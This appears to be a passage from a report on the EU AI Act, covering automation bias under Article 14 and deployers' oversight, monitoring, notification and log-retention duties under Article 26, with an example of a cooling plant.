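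Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also examine how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. Awareness is also a weak goal, because an operator can know about automation bias and still accept 11 of 20 wrong recommendations. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations an operator may accept. Results from seeded tests would be better evidence of effective oversight than a signed training sheet or a permanent on-screen warning.

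The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk as the Act defines it. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A cooling plant should keep them for several years, because six months of logs starting in October would not cover the summer.
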